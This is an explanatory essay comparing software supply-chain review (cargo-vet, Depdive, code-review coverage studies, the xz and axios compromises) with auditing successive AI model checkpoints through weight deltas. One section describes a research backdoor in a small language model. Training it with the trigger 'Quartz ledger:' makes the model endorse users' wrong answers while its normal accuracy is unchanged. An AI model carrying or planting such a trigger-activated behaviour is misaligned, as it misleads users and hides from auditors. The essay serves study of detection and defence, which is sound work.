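# Does code-review coverage logic carry over to auditing successive AI model checkpoints for planted backdoors?

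## What is being compared: a reviewed software release and an updated AI model?

Software supply-chain security protects programs from tampering on their way from developers to users. Most modern programs contain a lot of outside code, which changes too often for anyone to reread all of it for each new version. So reviewers usually trust a version that has already been approved, review only what has changed since, and accept the new version if the changes pass.

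Like software, AI models reach users through suppliers and come in successive versions, since developers often make a new model by adjusting an existing one. During this process, someone can plant a backdoor in the model, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. Whether the software shortcut would catch it is an open question. There seems to be no published work on the question in those terms, so an answer has to draw on two mostly separate literatures, and some of its steps are inferences.

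### Releases and code review

Programmers keep a project's source code in a repository, which stores every earlier version of the files. The most common system for this is Git. Each recorded revision is a commit, and a diff lists the lines added and deleted between two versions. A release is a version that the maintainers publish for others to use, and it normally includes many commits. In several programming languages, maintainers upload releases as packages to a public registry, from which other programs download them. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, point out that the registry holds its own copy of the code, which may differ from the repository's. They also note that one project may rely on hundreds of packages, including those its packages rely on, and that developers often pull in updates automatically with no security review.

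Imtiaz and Williams define code review as a manual check of code changes by any developer other than the author. Their measure, code review coverage, is the share of an update's changes that has had such a check.

The best-known description of code review is *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. A reviewer opens the diff in a web tool and comments on particular lines, the author answers or amends the code, and the reviewer approves. The median change was 24 lines long, about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files, and most had a single reviewer. Google urges its developers to keep changes small, and earlier research cited in the paper found fewer useful comments as changes grew. The employee who introduced review at Google mainly wanted code that other developers could understand, rather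 than better security. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a recent review, only two said that the comments had found a bug.

AI agents now write some of the changes that people review, but each change is still a limited number of lines of text that somebody can read. According to *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), agents' proposals on the code-hosting site GitHub tend to be smaller than those of human programmers and to touch fewer files. One analysis cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that, for every agent studied, larger changes were less likely to be accepted.

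### Checkpoints and weight deltas

A language model turns one piece of text into another through a long series of calculations with matrices, which are large tables of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training.

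Fine-tuning means training an existing checkpoint, called the base model, further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change all or nearly all of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires less computation. It keeps the original weights fixed and, for each large matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is the change to the large one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which holds a million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 16,000. But once the developer adds the product to the original matrix, all million entries may have changed.

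Either way, an auditor who holds both checkpoints can subtract one from the other. The result is the weight delta. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes it for each matrix as

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference),

where the reference is a model the auditor trusts. Like a diff, the delta is complete: anyone who adds it to the earlier checkpoint gets the later one back. Nothing that the fine-tune did to the weights can lie outside it.

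AI models can also be stored with the same tools as software. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, keeps them in Git repositories with commit histories, diffs and branches. But weight files are gigabytes in size and binary, meaning they store raw numbers in a form people can't read. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, a page on the platform's storage system, the Git repository therefore holds only a small pointer file, and the weights are stored elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* describes an older pointer format that contains a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the large file. When a new checkpoint replaces an old one, the diff shows only that one fingerprint has replaced another, so a reviewer can tell that the file has changed but not how. The Google study excluded such changes from its data because a change to binary files alone counted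 as zero lines of source.

### "Quartz ledger:"

Khilar's paper describes a backdoor small enough to follow from end to end. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with roughly 360 million weights, to answer questions about capital cities, phrased as a hesitant user might ask them. For example, the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito. The properly trained model ignores the suggestion and answers Lima.

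For the backdoored version, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one training prompt in eight and changed the desired answers to those prompts to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. Other prompts began with similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and kept their honest answers. The finished model still outputs "Lima" when the question has no prefix, but outputs "Quito" when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:".

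The phrase is the trigger, the input condition that activates the backdoor, and agreement with the user's wrong guess is the payload, the behaviour that results. Khilar tested the backdoor on 96 triggered prompts and 96 ordinary ones. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the payload, is close to 100% in a working backdoor of this kind. Accuracy on the ordinary prompts stayed at about 88%, where it would have been without the backdoor, so an owner who tested the model only on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

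Guessing the phrase is hopeless. The model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Quartz ledger:" takes up four tokens, so it is one of about six quintillion possible sequences of that length. Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weight delta instead, and it often succeeds on backdoors like this one.

### Forty lines and 360 million numbers

As an example, this section compares a new release of a calendar package, which changes forty lines in three files, with a new fine-tune of SmolLM2-360M.

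A competent reviewer can read the forty lines in a morning. Each line specifies an operation, and the reviewer can ask the author about any whose purpose is unclear. A software backdoor can also have a trigger, but the condition has to appear somewhere in the code. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a 2026 post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a file that attackers planted in a small package called typo-crypto in March 2025. The file did its damage only when it received an input that began with a set value. The same post describes newer packages whose harmful part stays encrypted, with the key kept elsewhere, so that even an analyst with all the source cannot reliably read it. A reviewer can still reject an encrypted block that nobody can explain.

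Reviewers can't explain the individual number changes in a fine-tune by reading them. Khilar froze the table that gives each token its starting values and trained the rest of the model, which left hundreds of millions of weights free to change. In the matrices Khilar compared, the change from an ordinary clean fine-tune was only 0.06% to 0.11% of the size of the base weights, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares. A reviewer could print every change and find no entry that was recognizably about Peru or quartz. A policy of rejecting any change that nobody can explain would therefore reject every fine-tune.

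### Who could plant a flaw

Software has a long record of real supply-chain attacks. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry security specification, sorts them by where the attacker got in. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, committed code that redirected funds to the contractor. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform, the system that turns source code into the finished program, so that it inserted malicious behaviour during each build. Reviewers could have read every line of the SolarWinds source without finding that behaviour. SLSA therefore treats source integrity and build integrity separately. It offers little protection against a producer who is malicious from the start.

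Attackers can also succeed by deceiving a maintainer. AWS has medium confidence that a single North Korean group compromised the packages debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios in March 2026. In each case the attackers tricked a trusted maintainer and then published a harmful update. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. Wiz Research, cited by AWS, estimates that the debug and chalk updates affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

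The obvious suspect for planting a backdoor in a model is a third-party fine-tuner. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how outsiders adapt openly available models and upload the results, which people who had no part in the training then build into products. A malicious fine-tuner resembles a malicious package maintainer and controls the entire delta between the original model and the uploaded one.

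A data poisoner doesn't need to touch the weights, and instead slips doctored examples into data that someone else will train on. In a 2025 presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev said that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data, or one part in 100,000, can induce failures, and warned that fine-tuning may be vulnerable to the same attack. The closest software counterpart is probably an outside contributor, but a contributor's code appears in the release as written, and Git records who wrote it. Poisoned examples pass through training first, and no record links a given weight to a given example.

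An intruder could also tamper with the training system, as the SolarWinds intruders did with the build system. That parallel is an inference from the software cases.

### Accidents and plants

Most flaws in software are mistakes, such as forgetting to check the length of an input. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classifies flaws by their origin, when they entered the system, and where they are in it. Of the 50 documented flaws it covers, 32 were inadvertent, 10 were malicious, and 8 came from features that someone added on purpose without meaning harm. The sample was not random, so these proportions are weak evidence about software in general.

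They separated accidental flaws from malicious ones because the two call for different defenses, and that reason matters more here than the counts. If most flaws are accidental, they argued, more code review and testing may reduce the number reasonably well. If the serious ones are malicious, those measures are much less likely to help, and the money may be better spent on hiring trustworthy programmers or on penetration testing. Accidental flaws tend to survive because they lie in code that seldom runs, whereas whoever plants a flaw is trying to hide it and may disguise it as an honest mistake.

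Much of the evidence on how well code review works concerns accidental flaws, whereas a model backdoor is planted deliberately. A success rate measured on forgotten input checks is therefore, at best, an optimistic guide to how well reviewers would catch flaws planted by someone who expects the review. There is a little direct evidence from software. SLSA lists a case in which a researcher deliberately submitted vulnerabilities to the Linux kernel as proposed changes. Two-person review caught most of them, but some got through.

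### The question

A full audit examines all of one version without relying on any earlier version. A delta audit examines only what changed between two versions and relies on the earlier one being sound.

Both literatures already use delta audits, which examine what has changed since a trusted version. Imtiaz and Williams's tool assumes that the user trusts the current version of a package, and it analyses only the code that is new in the update. Khilar's auditor starts from a trusted base model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base was benign until somebody fine-tuned it. However, examining a code change is different from examining a weight change. A person can read a code diff and judge what the program will now do. An auditor with a weight delta knows exactly which weights changed but must infer how the model will behave, including on inputs that nobody has thought to try.

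Suppose an auditor has good grounds to trust one checkpoint, has complete copies of it and its successor, and has examined the delta between them with the best available methods without finding a backdoor. Can the auditor conclude that the successor has no backdoor, or only that it probably has none? If the latter, how high is that probability?

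## How does reviewing only the changes vouch for a whole release?

In software, the step from "the changes are fine" to "the release is fine" is an argument by induction. Someone establishes that an early version, v₀, has a desirable property, such as containing no malicious code. Reviewers then check that each later change preserves the property. If they are right every time, the newest version has it too, even if nobody has ever read that version from beginning to end. With P(v) standing for "version v has the property", the argument is:

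1. P(v₀) is true.
2. For every i from 1 to n, if P(vᵢ₋₁) is true, then P(vᵢ) is true.
3. Therefore P(vₙ) is true.

This reasoning works for any number of versions, but only if reviewers assess every change correctly. If they skip or misjudge one, they can't conclude that any version after it is safe until someone does a new full audit. If nobody ever checked v₀, careful review of the changes still supports a weaker conclusion, that they added nothing harmful to what was already there.

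### Cargo-vet

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a tool called cargo-vet around this argument. It is for programs written in Rust, whose packages are called crates. When Mozilla wrote the tool's manual, *Cargo Vet*, Firefox used 406 crates from the public registry, Crates.io.

A project that uses cargo-vet keeps a file of audit records. A record with one version number represents a full audit. A record with two, such as "1.2.3 -> 1.2.4", represents a delta audit, in which the auditor judged that the changes preserve the property being audited. In the manual's sample file, Alice audits all of version 1.2.3 of a crate called bar, and Bob audits the changes from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4. Cargo-vet then accepts version 1.2.4 based on the two records together.

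Mozilla's *The Cargo Vet Algorithm* describes how the tool decides whether a version passes. It treats each version as a point and each delta audit as an arrow from one point to another. A full audit is an arrow from an imaginary empty version, because every line is new compared with an empty package. A version passes if a path of arrows leads to it from the empty version.

Reviewing only the changes can save a great deal of reading. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, three crates need checking. Two have earlier audits, and their diffs are 10 and 253 lines long. The third has no earlier audit, so the auditor must read all 2,033 lines. If the project decides to trust Mozilla's audit records, which cover another version of that crate, the auditor only has to read a 17-line diff.

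The property must be specific enough for an auditor to check. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines "safe-to-deploy" to mean that a crate will not introduce a serious security vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. Auditors must read enough to understand every use of powerful functions, such as those that open files, and every "unsafe" block, where the programmer can bypass Rust's usual memory protections. They don't have to review all of the crate's logic. A complicated text parser that has neither, and that exchanges little with the rest of the program, can do only limited harm. Mozilla gives this as one reason Rust makes it easier to judge a new version from a diff.

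Most projects don't begin with a full audit. When a project adopts cargo-vet, the tool adds all its existing crates to a list of exemptions, which pass without review. An exemption counts as an arrow from the empty version, just as a full audit does, so a new version can pass because someone reviewed ten changed lines, even if nobody has examined the thousands of lines already there. Mozilla's *How it Works* acknowledges that auditing against an unknown base may seem odd, but maintains that it gives meaningful protection against future attacks. That seems right, because an attacker who takes over a package next month will have to put the harmful code in a change. Reviewing changes doesn't protect against harmful code that was there already.

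Mozilla's *Audit Entries* also warns that an auditor can't always judge a diff without inspecting part of the base version. Suppose the calendar package already has a function that deletes whatever file it receives, and until now has used it only on its own temporary files. An update adds one line that calls the function on a file named in an incoming invitation. The new line looks like routine tidying. To see the danger, a reviewer has to look up the old function, which the diff doesn't show. Mozilla requires that the property actually survive the change, and that auditors read enough of the surrounding code to be sure it does.

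*Trusting code in the wild*, a 2024 survey of Rust developers, found that respondents were unlikely to review all the changes in an update to a dependency (a package that their own program relies on) before accepting it. In 44 responses, developers described skimming the changes for anything noteworthy, and in 29 responses they mentioned how hard it is to review them all.

### Depdive

Cargo-vet records audits by people who use a package. Imtiaz and Williams wanted to know how much review the package's own developers had already done. Their tool, Depdive, takes the name of a package, the version a user has now and the version on offer. It then works in four steps:

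1. It downloads both versions from the registry and finds the corresponding commits in the project's repository. For this it relies on tags, which are labels that maintainers attach to the commit behind each release.
2. It compares the package with the repository and sets aside the phantom artifacts, meaning files or changed lines in the package that it can't trace to the repository.
3. It matches every other added or deleted line to the commit that added or deleted it.
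4. It checks each of those commits for a second person. A commit counts as reviewed if someone used GitHub's review feature on it, if one account proposed it and a different account merged it into the project, if its author and its committer are different accounts, or if an outside review tool left a mark on it. Two automated accounts don't count as two people.

Code review coverage is the number of changed lines in reviewed commits divided by the number of changed lines that Depdive could match to any commit.

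For example, suppose the 40 changed lines in the calendar release come from three commits. An outside contributor wrote 24, and a maintainer reviewed them. One maintainer proposed another 4, and a second maintainer merged them without comment. A maintainer added the last 12 with nobody else involved. Coverage is (24 + 4) / 40, or 70%.

Now suppose the published package also contains a 60-line installation script that isn't in the repository. Depdive lists the script separately as a phantom file, and coverage stays at 70%. If the script counted as unreviewed code, coverage would be 28 / 100, or 28%. Imtiaz and Williams considered counting phantom files that way but decided against it because many of them come from a build tool that converts source code into another form, and someone may well have reviewed the source.

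Imtiaz and Williams ran Depdive on the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, using data from the end of 2021. Depdive could analyse 24,944 of the 33,895 updates they selected. The table shows their main results.

| Registry | Updates with a phantom file | Median coverage of an update | Updates fully reviewed | Packages with every update fully reviewed |
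|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 1.9% | 42.9% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 34.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | 34.3% | 52.7% | 24.3% | 20.8% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 6.0% | 31.0% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| All four | 20.1% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 9.0% |

Across the four registries, 52.5% of updates had only partial review and 36.5% had none. Coverage tended to be either very high or very low. The researchers say this is because maintainers of small projects check what outsiders send them but not each other's work, and because some projects have only one maintainer. Well-known organisations such as Google and AWS tended to review every update fully.

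The last column matters most because the induction requires every update to be reviewed, and an average can hide a gap. If a package has ten updates of 100 lines each, and reviewers cover nine of them fully and half of the tenth, overall coverage is 95%. But an attacker needs only a few of the 50 unread lines, and every later version inherits them. In 91% of the packages, at least one recent update was not fully reviewed.

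Some of those breaks may be harmless. About a tenth of all updates were larger than the median and had coverage above 90% but below 100%. Their unreviewed commits often changed only documentation or configuration files. When Imtiaz and Williams sent results to maintainers, 80 of the 96 who replied agreed at least partly with the analysis of their package. Maintainers most often objected that documentation and configuration files shouldn't count. The researchers answered that attackers had already used one such file, a package's dependency list, to bring in a malicious package.

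The measure can err in both directions. Depdive misses reviews that happen outside GitHub, as seven maintainers pointed out. For npm, it often covers only part of a package, because the published JavaScript is translated from another language. On the other hand, 31.5% of the commits it counted as reviewed qualified only because one account had proposed them and another merged them, which doesn't prove that anyone read the code. A dishonest maintainer could also open a second account to approve their own changes.

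Most phantom files seem to be innocent. Nearly nine in ten of those in npm were JavaScript files of kinds that build tools produce, and almost half of those in PyPI were machine-generated C and C++ files. Others, such as the hidden files that Apple computers leave in folders, were probably included by mistake. Because innocent phantom files are so common, a malicious one may not stand out.

### The xz backdoor

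XZ Utils is a compression package that many Linux systems include. On March 29, 2024, Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, told a security mailing list that the package's two latest releases contained a backdoor (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had become suspicious because remote logins were using too much processing power. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. The backdoor was in a library that the login program loads on some versions of Linux. It let attackers with a particular private key run commands on the machine without logging in.

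Most of the harmful code was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. Compression projects often keep unusual or damaged files for testing, so two more were unremarkable. The rest was a line in a build script that was only in the release archives, which maintainers publish so that others can build the program. When someone built a Debian or Red Hat style package from one of these archives, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into the library. Freund (2024) noted in a follow-up message that building directly from the Git repository would not insert the backdoor. Larhzu (2024), the project's long-standing maintainer, confirms in *xz backdoor* that the test files are harmless without the script, which was never in Git.

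The mismatch between archive and repository wouldn't have looked strange. Przymus and Durieux (2025) explain in *Wolves in the Repository* that release archives normally differ from the Git version because of the tools that prepare them. The altered script was one of the files those tools add automatically, and the project had set Git to ignore it. The maintainer later judged even that setting correct in review notes on Tukaani, the project's website.

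XZ Utils didn't reach Linux systems through any of the registries that Depdive covers, so we can only infer what Depdive would have reported. It would have listed the script as a phantom file, probably among harmless ones, and left it out of the coverage figure. If a second developer had reviewed every commit, coverage could have been 100% even though nobody had reviewed the line that set off the attack.

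Comparing each release archive with the previous one would have shown the line. Cargo-vet works this way, showing auditors the published crate rather than the code in the repository. But someone would still have had to recognise a deliberately obscure line in a build script as harmful.

A check on who made the release would have passed. The attacker, under the name Jia Tan, first proposed a change in October 2021, had write access to the repository by 2022 and made a first release that December. Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored archives in 2024, so the signatures were genuine. Cargo-vet's option to trust a publisher for a period without auditing each release would have offered no protection against a trusted maintainer like this one.

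The discovery also cast doubt on earlier versions, since Jia Tan's help in reviewing or releasing them was no longer a reason to trust them. According to Przymus and Durieux, the original maintainer had to go back through almost three years of commits, and eight turned out to be malicious.

### Five assumptions

The induction supports a conclusion about the whole release only if five assumptions hold. None of them is guaranteed in software, but developers have ways to check most of them.

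1. *The list of changes is complete.* A line in a diff may bring in code from somewhere else, as happened in the axios attack of March 2026. Both malicious releases, according to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, added an extra dependency. In the one that Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise* compares with the clean version, this was the only change. That other package contained the harmful code, which ran as soon as someone installed it. A reviewer who read the whole axios diff and stopped there would have missed the attack. Cargo-vet guards against this by requiring audits of a project's dependencies, and of their dependencies in turn.

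2. *Each change can be examined separately.* Sometimes it can't, as in the example of the function that deletes files. The xz maintainer had the same difficulty when reviewing old commits. In the notes on Tukaani, the maintainer approves some commits only as a group, and for one tangled series recommends reviewing just the final outcome. Reviewers of code can usually cope by reading more of the surrounding program. But the more of the old version they have to read, the less a delta audit saves, and in the extreme case it becomes a full audit.

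3. *Examination tends to reveal a flaw.* Coverage counts the lines that a second person was responsible for checking. It doesn't measure detection probability, the chance that a reviewer who examines a flaw recognises it as one. If a flaw is equally likely to be on any changed line, the chance of catching it is coverage multiplied by detection probability. With coverage of 70% and a detection probability of 50%, that is 35%. An attacker who can choose where to put the flaw will do better than this formula suggests. One of the malicious xz commits added a single full stop at the start of a line in a build file, and this was enough to disable the check for a security feature. A reviewer could easily read that line and approve it. Mozilla's manual for cargo-vet concedes that there is "no real way" to check an auditor's work, and advises projects to accept audits only from people they know and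 trust.

4. *Sound changes on a sound base give a sound whole.* If every auditor meets Mozilla's standard, and establishes that the property holds in the new version, this follows automatically. But reviewers often ask the easier question of whether a change looks sound in itself, and changes that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. In June 2023 a little-known contributor gave XZ Utils a feature that lets the program choose between versions of a function as it starts up, for a small gain in speed. The backdoor later depended on that feature. Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether the contribution was genuine or part of the attack. A reviewer in 2023 could reasonably have approved it either way.

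5. *What is shipped is what was reviewed.* The xz archives broke this assumption with one script. The malicious axios release broke it more completely. Endor Labs found no commit or tag for it in the axios repository, because the attacker had uploaded it by hand with a stolen access token. There was no change for the project's reviewers to look at. A missing tag is a weak warning by itself, since Depdive failed on 17% of the updates in its study for lack of one. A stronger check is to rebuild the package from the reviewed source and compare the results, but this often fails for innocent reasons. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried it on npm packages that had no signed record of where they came from. They managed to rebuild and compare 50.9% of them, and 52.9% of those matched, even after they disregarded differences in documentation and other files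 that don't affect how the program runs. That is a match for about 27% of the packages they tried. Among the mismatches they investigated across several registries, the most common cause was a different version of a build tool or dependency.

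## Does more review coverage mean fewer flaws get through?

If reviewing code tends to reveal its flaws, the parts of a program with the highest review coverage should have the fewest. Researchers have tested this in several large projects. Most of them counted accidental defects, which are common enough for statistical analysis.

### Qt, VTK and ITK

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt (a toolkit for building applications), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). They dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review. For each component, meaning a directory of source code, they calculated the share of changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six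 months after the release.

A large component that changes often may have many defects however well people review it. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula of the form

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

where y is based on the number of defects and each x is a property of the component, such as its coverage, its size, its earlier defects or the number of people who worked on it. The β for coverage estimates how defects vary with coverage when the other properties stay the same.

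Coverage made a significant difference to the estimates in two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK 5.10.0. For a typical Qt 5.0.0 component, the formula predicts at least one defect if coverage is below 60%, and at least two if it is below 6%. In VTK, the threshold for one defect is 29%. These predictions are the basis for the paper's headline estimate that low coverage goes with up to two additional defects. But the researchers rounded every positive fraction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 1.1 defects counts as two.

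In Qt 5.0.0, 90% of all components had 100% review coverage, as did 222 (87%) of the 254 components with a defect after release. Because full coverage was so common, these raw counts are harder to interpret, and it is fairer to compare how often fully reviewed components had a defect with how often the others did. The last column of this table comes from subtracting the paper's figures for fully reviewed components from its totals.

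| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect | Other components with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects than the rest only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK they had a defect more often, possibly because components that change a lot get more reviews and have more defects. Yet Qt 5.1.0 is one of the two releases in which the regression showed no significant effect of coverage. In Qt 5.0.0, the regression showed a significant effect but the simple comparison did not. Because the result depends on the method of analysis, the estimated size of the effect deserves little confidence.

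Part of the Qt 5.0.0 result may also come from nine components for communicating through serial ports, which had many defects and review coverage of 10% or less. Developers had begun them before Qt adopted its review tool, in an experimental area with lax rules. New experimental code might well have had more defects even with careful review.

Coverage also doesn't distinguish a careful review from a quick approval. McIntosh and colleagues therefore studied participation in reviews, using only components with full coverage. They measured the share of changes that only the author had approved, the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share on which nobody else had commented. They left out VTK because it had only eight fully reviewed components. In the other three releases, components with less discussion had more defects. Self-approval and hasty approval were each linked to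 defects in one of the two Qt releases.

The largest estimate is five additional defects, for Qt 5.0.0 components in which at least 84% of the changes had no approver other than their own author. But Imtiaz and Williams would count those changes as unreviewed, so this estimate partly reflects low coverage too.

### Sony Mobile and Chrome

In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues repeated the analysis on a Sony smartphone's software, a project with about 1,000 authors and 20,000 commits. Their regression estimated whether a component would have any defect after release. Review coverage didn't improve the estimates, whether measured by commits or by changed lines. Self-approval, hurried reviews and discussion length didn't improve them either.

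The share of a component's commits that came from Sony's own developers did help predict defects. About 30% of the components came from outside, mainly from Android and the chipmaker Qualcomm. When Sony brought in new versions of this code, reviewers checked for conflicts with Sony's own changes but often overlooked outside code that merged cleanly. In the regression, the estimated odds of a defect were about a quarter as high for a component written entirely at Sony as for one written entirely elsewhere.

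Shimagaki and colleagues treat this share as a measure of coverage because Sony's engineers hadn't reviewed the individual outside commits. But the share also reflects how well the engineers knew the code. In a follow-up survey of senior engineers, 92% agreed that components with a lot of outside code took more time and effort to understand, extend or repair. So the result can't separate the benefit of reviewing code from the benefit of having written it.

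Components also tended to have more defects when authors alone tested their own changes. One engineer defended the practice by saying nobody else understood the component well enough to test it properly. But four of the five engineering teams the researchers interviewed admitted that an author's view of the code can bias the test.

However, Shimagaki and colleagues cite a finding by Bavota and Russo that unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed code.

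The most thorough challenge to the Qt results came from Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* McIntosh gave them the original data, and they repeated an extended version of the analysis that McIntosh's team published in 2016. They then applied the same method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser.

They compared regressions with and without the review measures, using adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in defects that a regression accounts for, with a deduction for each property it uses. For the two Qt releases, adjusted R² was 0.62 and 0.66 with the review measures and 0.61 and 0.64 without them. In four of the six Chrome releases it was the same either way, and in the other two the review measures added 0.01 and 0.02. How people had reviewed a component therefore added almost no information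 about its later defects beyond what its size, authors and earlier defects already provided.

Individual measures were also unstable. Discussion length appeared to matter in Qt but not in Chrome. The original analysis found that hurried reviews were one of the strongest predictors for Qt 5.1, but it had dropped that measure for Qt 5.0 because it overlapped too much with others. When Krutauz and colleagues discussed their findings with McIntosh, he said he didn't believe review measures could outperform the traditional ones.

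To find out why the results varied, the researchers built Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which measures depend directly on others. They found no direct link between any review measure and later defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. Comparing only discussion and defects would show a connection, even if the files' history accounted for both.

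These studies don't show that review is useless. Chrome's developers must review every change, so there was no variation in coverage to study, and Krutauz and colleagues tested how people reviewed rather than whether they did. Counts of defects after release also leave out the ones reviewers caught. A regression compares components with one another, so it can't be used to estimate how many defects the project would have had without review. But the studies don't justify inferring from 90% coverage that reviewers have found 90% of the flaws.

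### Security flaws in Chromium OS

A more direct approach is to study why some reviewers notice a flaw in a change and others don't. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, did this for Chromium OS, an open-source operating system from Google that requires review of every change. They searched about 400,000 reviews for comments with words such as "overflow" and "race", read the likely ones, and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security flaw. They then traced security flaws listed in the project's bug tracker back to the commits that introduced them, and found 374 reviews that had missed one.

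Because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways, 516 out of 890 isn't a detection probability. The types of flaw in each group are more informative:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
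| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers were good at catching flaws visible in a few lines, such as a call to a dangerous function, which looks wrong wherever it appears. They did badly when finding the flaw required running the program or understanding much more of it. For example, a reviewer can't tell from one line that it uses memory the program has already freed, because the code that frees it may be in another file.

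Paul and colleagues also fitted a regression to see which factors were associated with catching the flaw. The strongest predictor was the number of directories a change touched. The more it touched, the less likely reviewers were to find the flaw. If the change was a bug fix, the odds of catching the flaw were about 4.5 times as high, perhaps because reviewers take more care with bug fixes. Reviewers did better with files they had often reviewed before, but those with more reviewing experience overall did slightly worse, which the researchers suggest may be due to fatigue or haste. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Measured review coverage would have been the same for all 890 changes, because somebody had reviewed each of them.

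Experiments with known flaws also suggest that detection is uneven. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven confirmed vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. In another experiment, which used programs that fail to check their input, many developers who had missed a flaw found it after being warned it was there, but 60 participants still couldn't find it.

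Someone who plants a flaw can also choose its type, and has every reason to avoid the types that reviewers usually notice.

### The University of Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would accept deliberately flawed patches (proposed changes) from strangers. According to SLSA, review caught most of the flawed patches, but some got through. That account conflicts with a May 2021 report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which a researcher at the university quoted in an email to the kernel developers (Lu (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*).

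The researchers sent four patches for the experiment under two false names. Maintainers recognised three of them as wrong. They accepted the fourth, but it was correct because its author, who had meant to introduce a flaw, had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The researchers mistakenly sent a fifth patch, which they said was an honest fix, under one of the false names. Maintainers ignored it because by then they knew the name was false. In their paper, since retracted, the researchers had described the accepted patch as flawed, and SLSA's version may come from that claim.

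In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department accepts the board's conclusions and agrees that one of the four patches was valid. It also says that all four "were stopped before making it past the review stage", but according to the board, the valid patch entered the kernel's repository and a maintainer later asked for its removal because of the false name.

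The board concluded that review had worked as intended. Its members include prominent kernel developers, who were judging a process they help run, though the university had no obvious reason to flatter them. The larger problem is the sample of only three flawed patches. If maintainers caught such patches only half the time, they would still catch all three one time in eight.

The affair produced a much larger body of evidence by accident. In April 2021, after seven months of silence, the Minnesota group sent more patches of poor quality. Many kernel developers suspected another trick. They stopped accepting patches from the university and re-reviewed 435 earlier commits, nearly all of them by its researchers. The board reported the results about two weeks later, as Lu quotes them:

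| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problem | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

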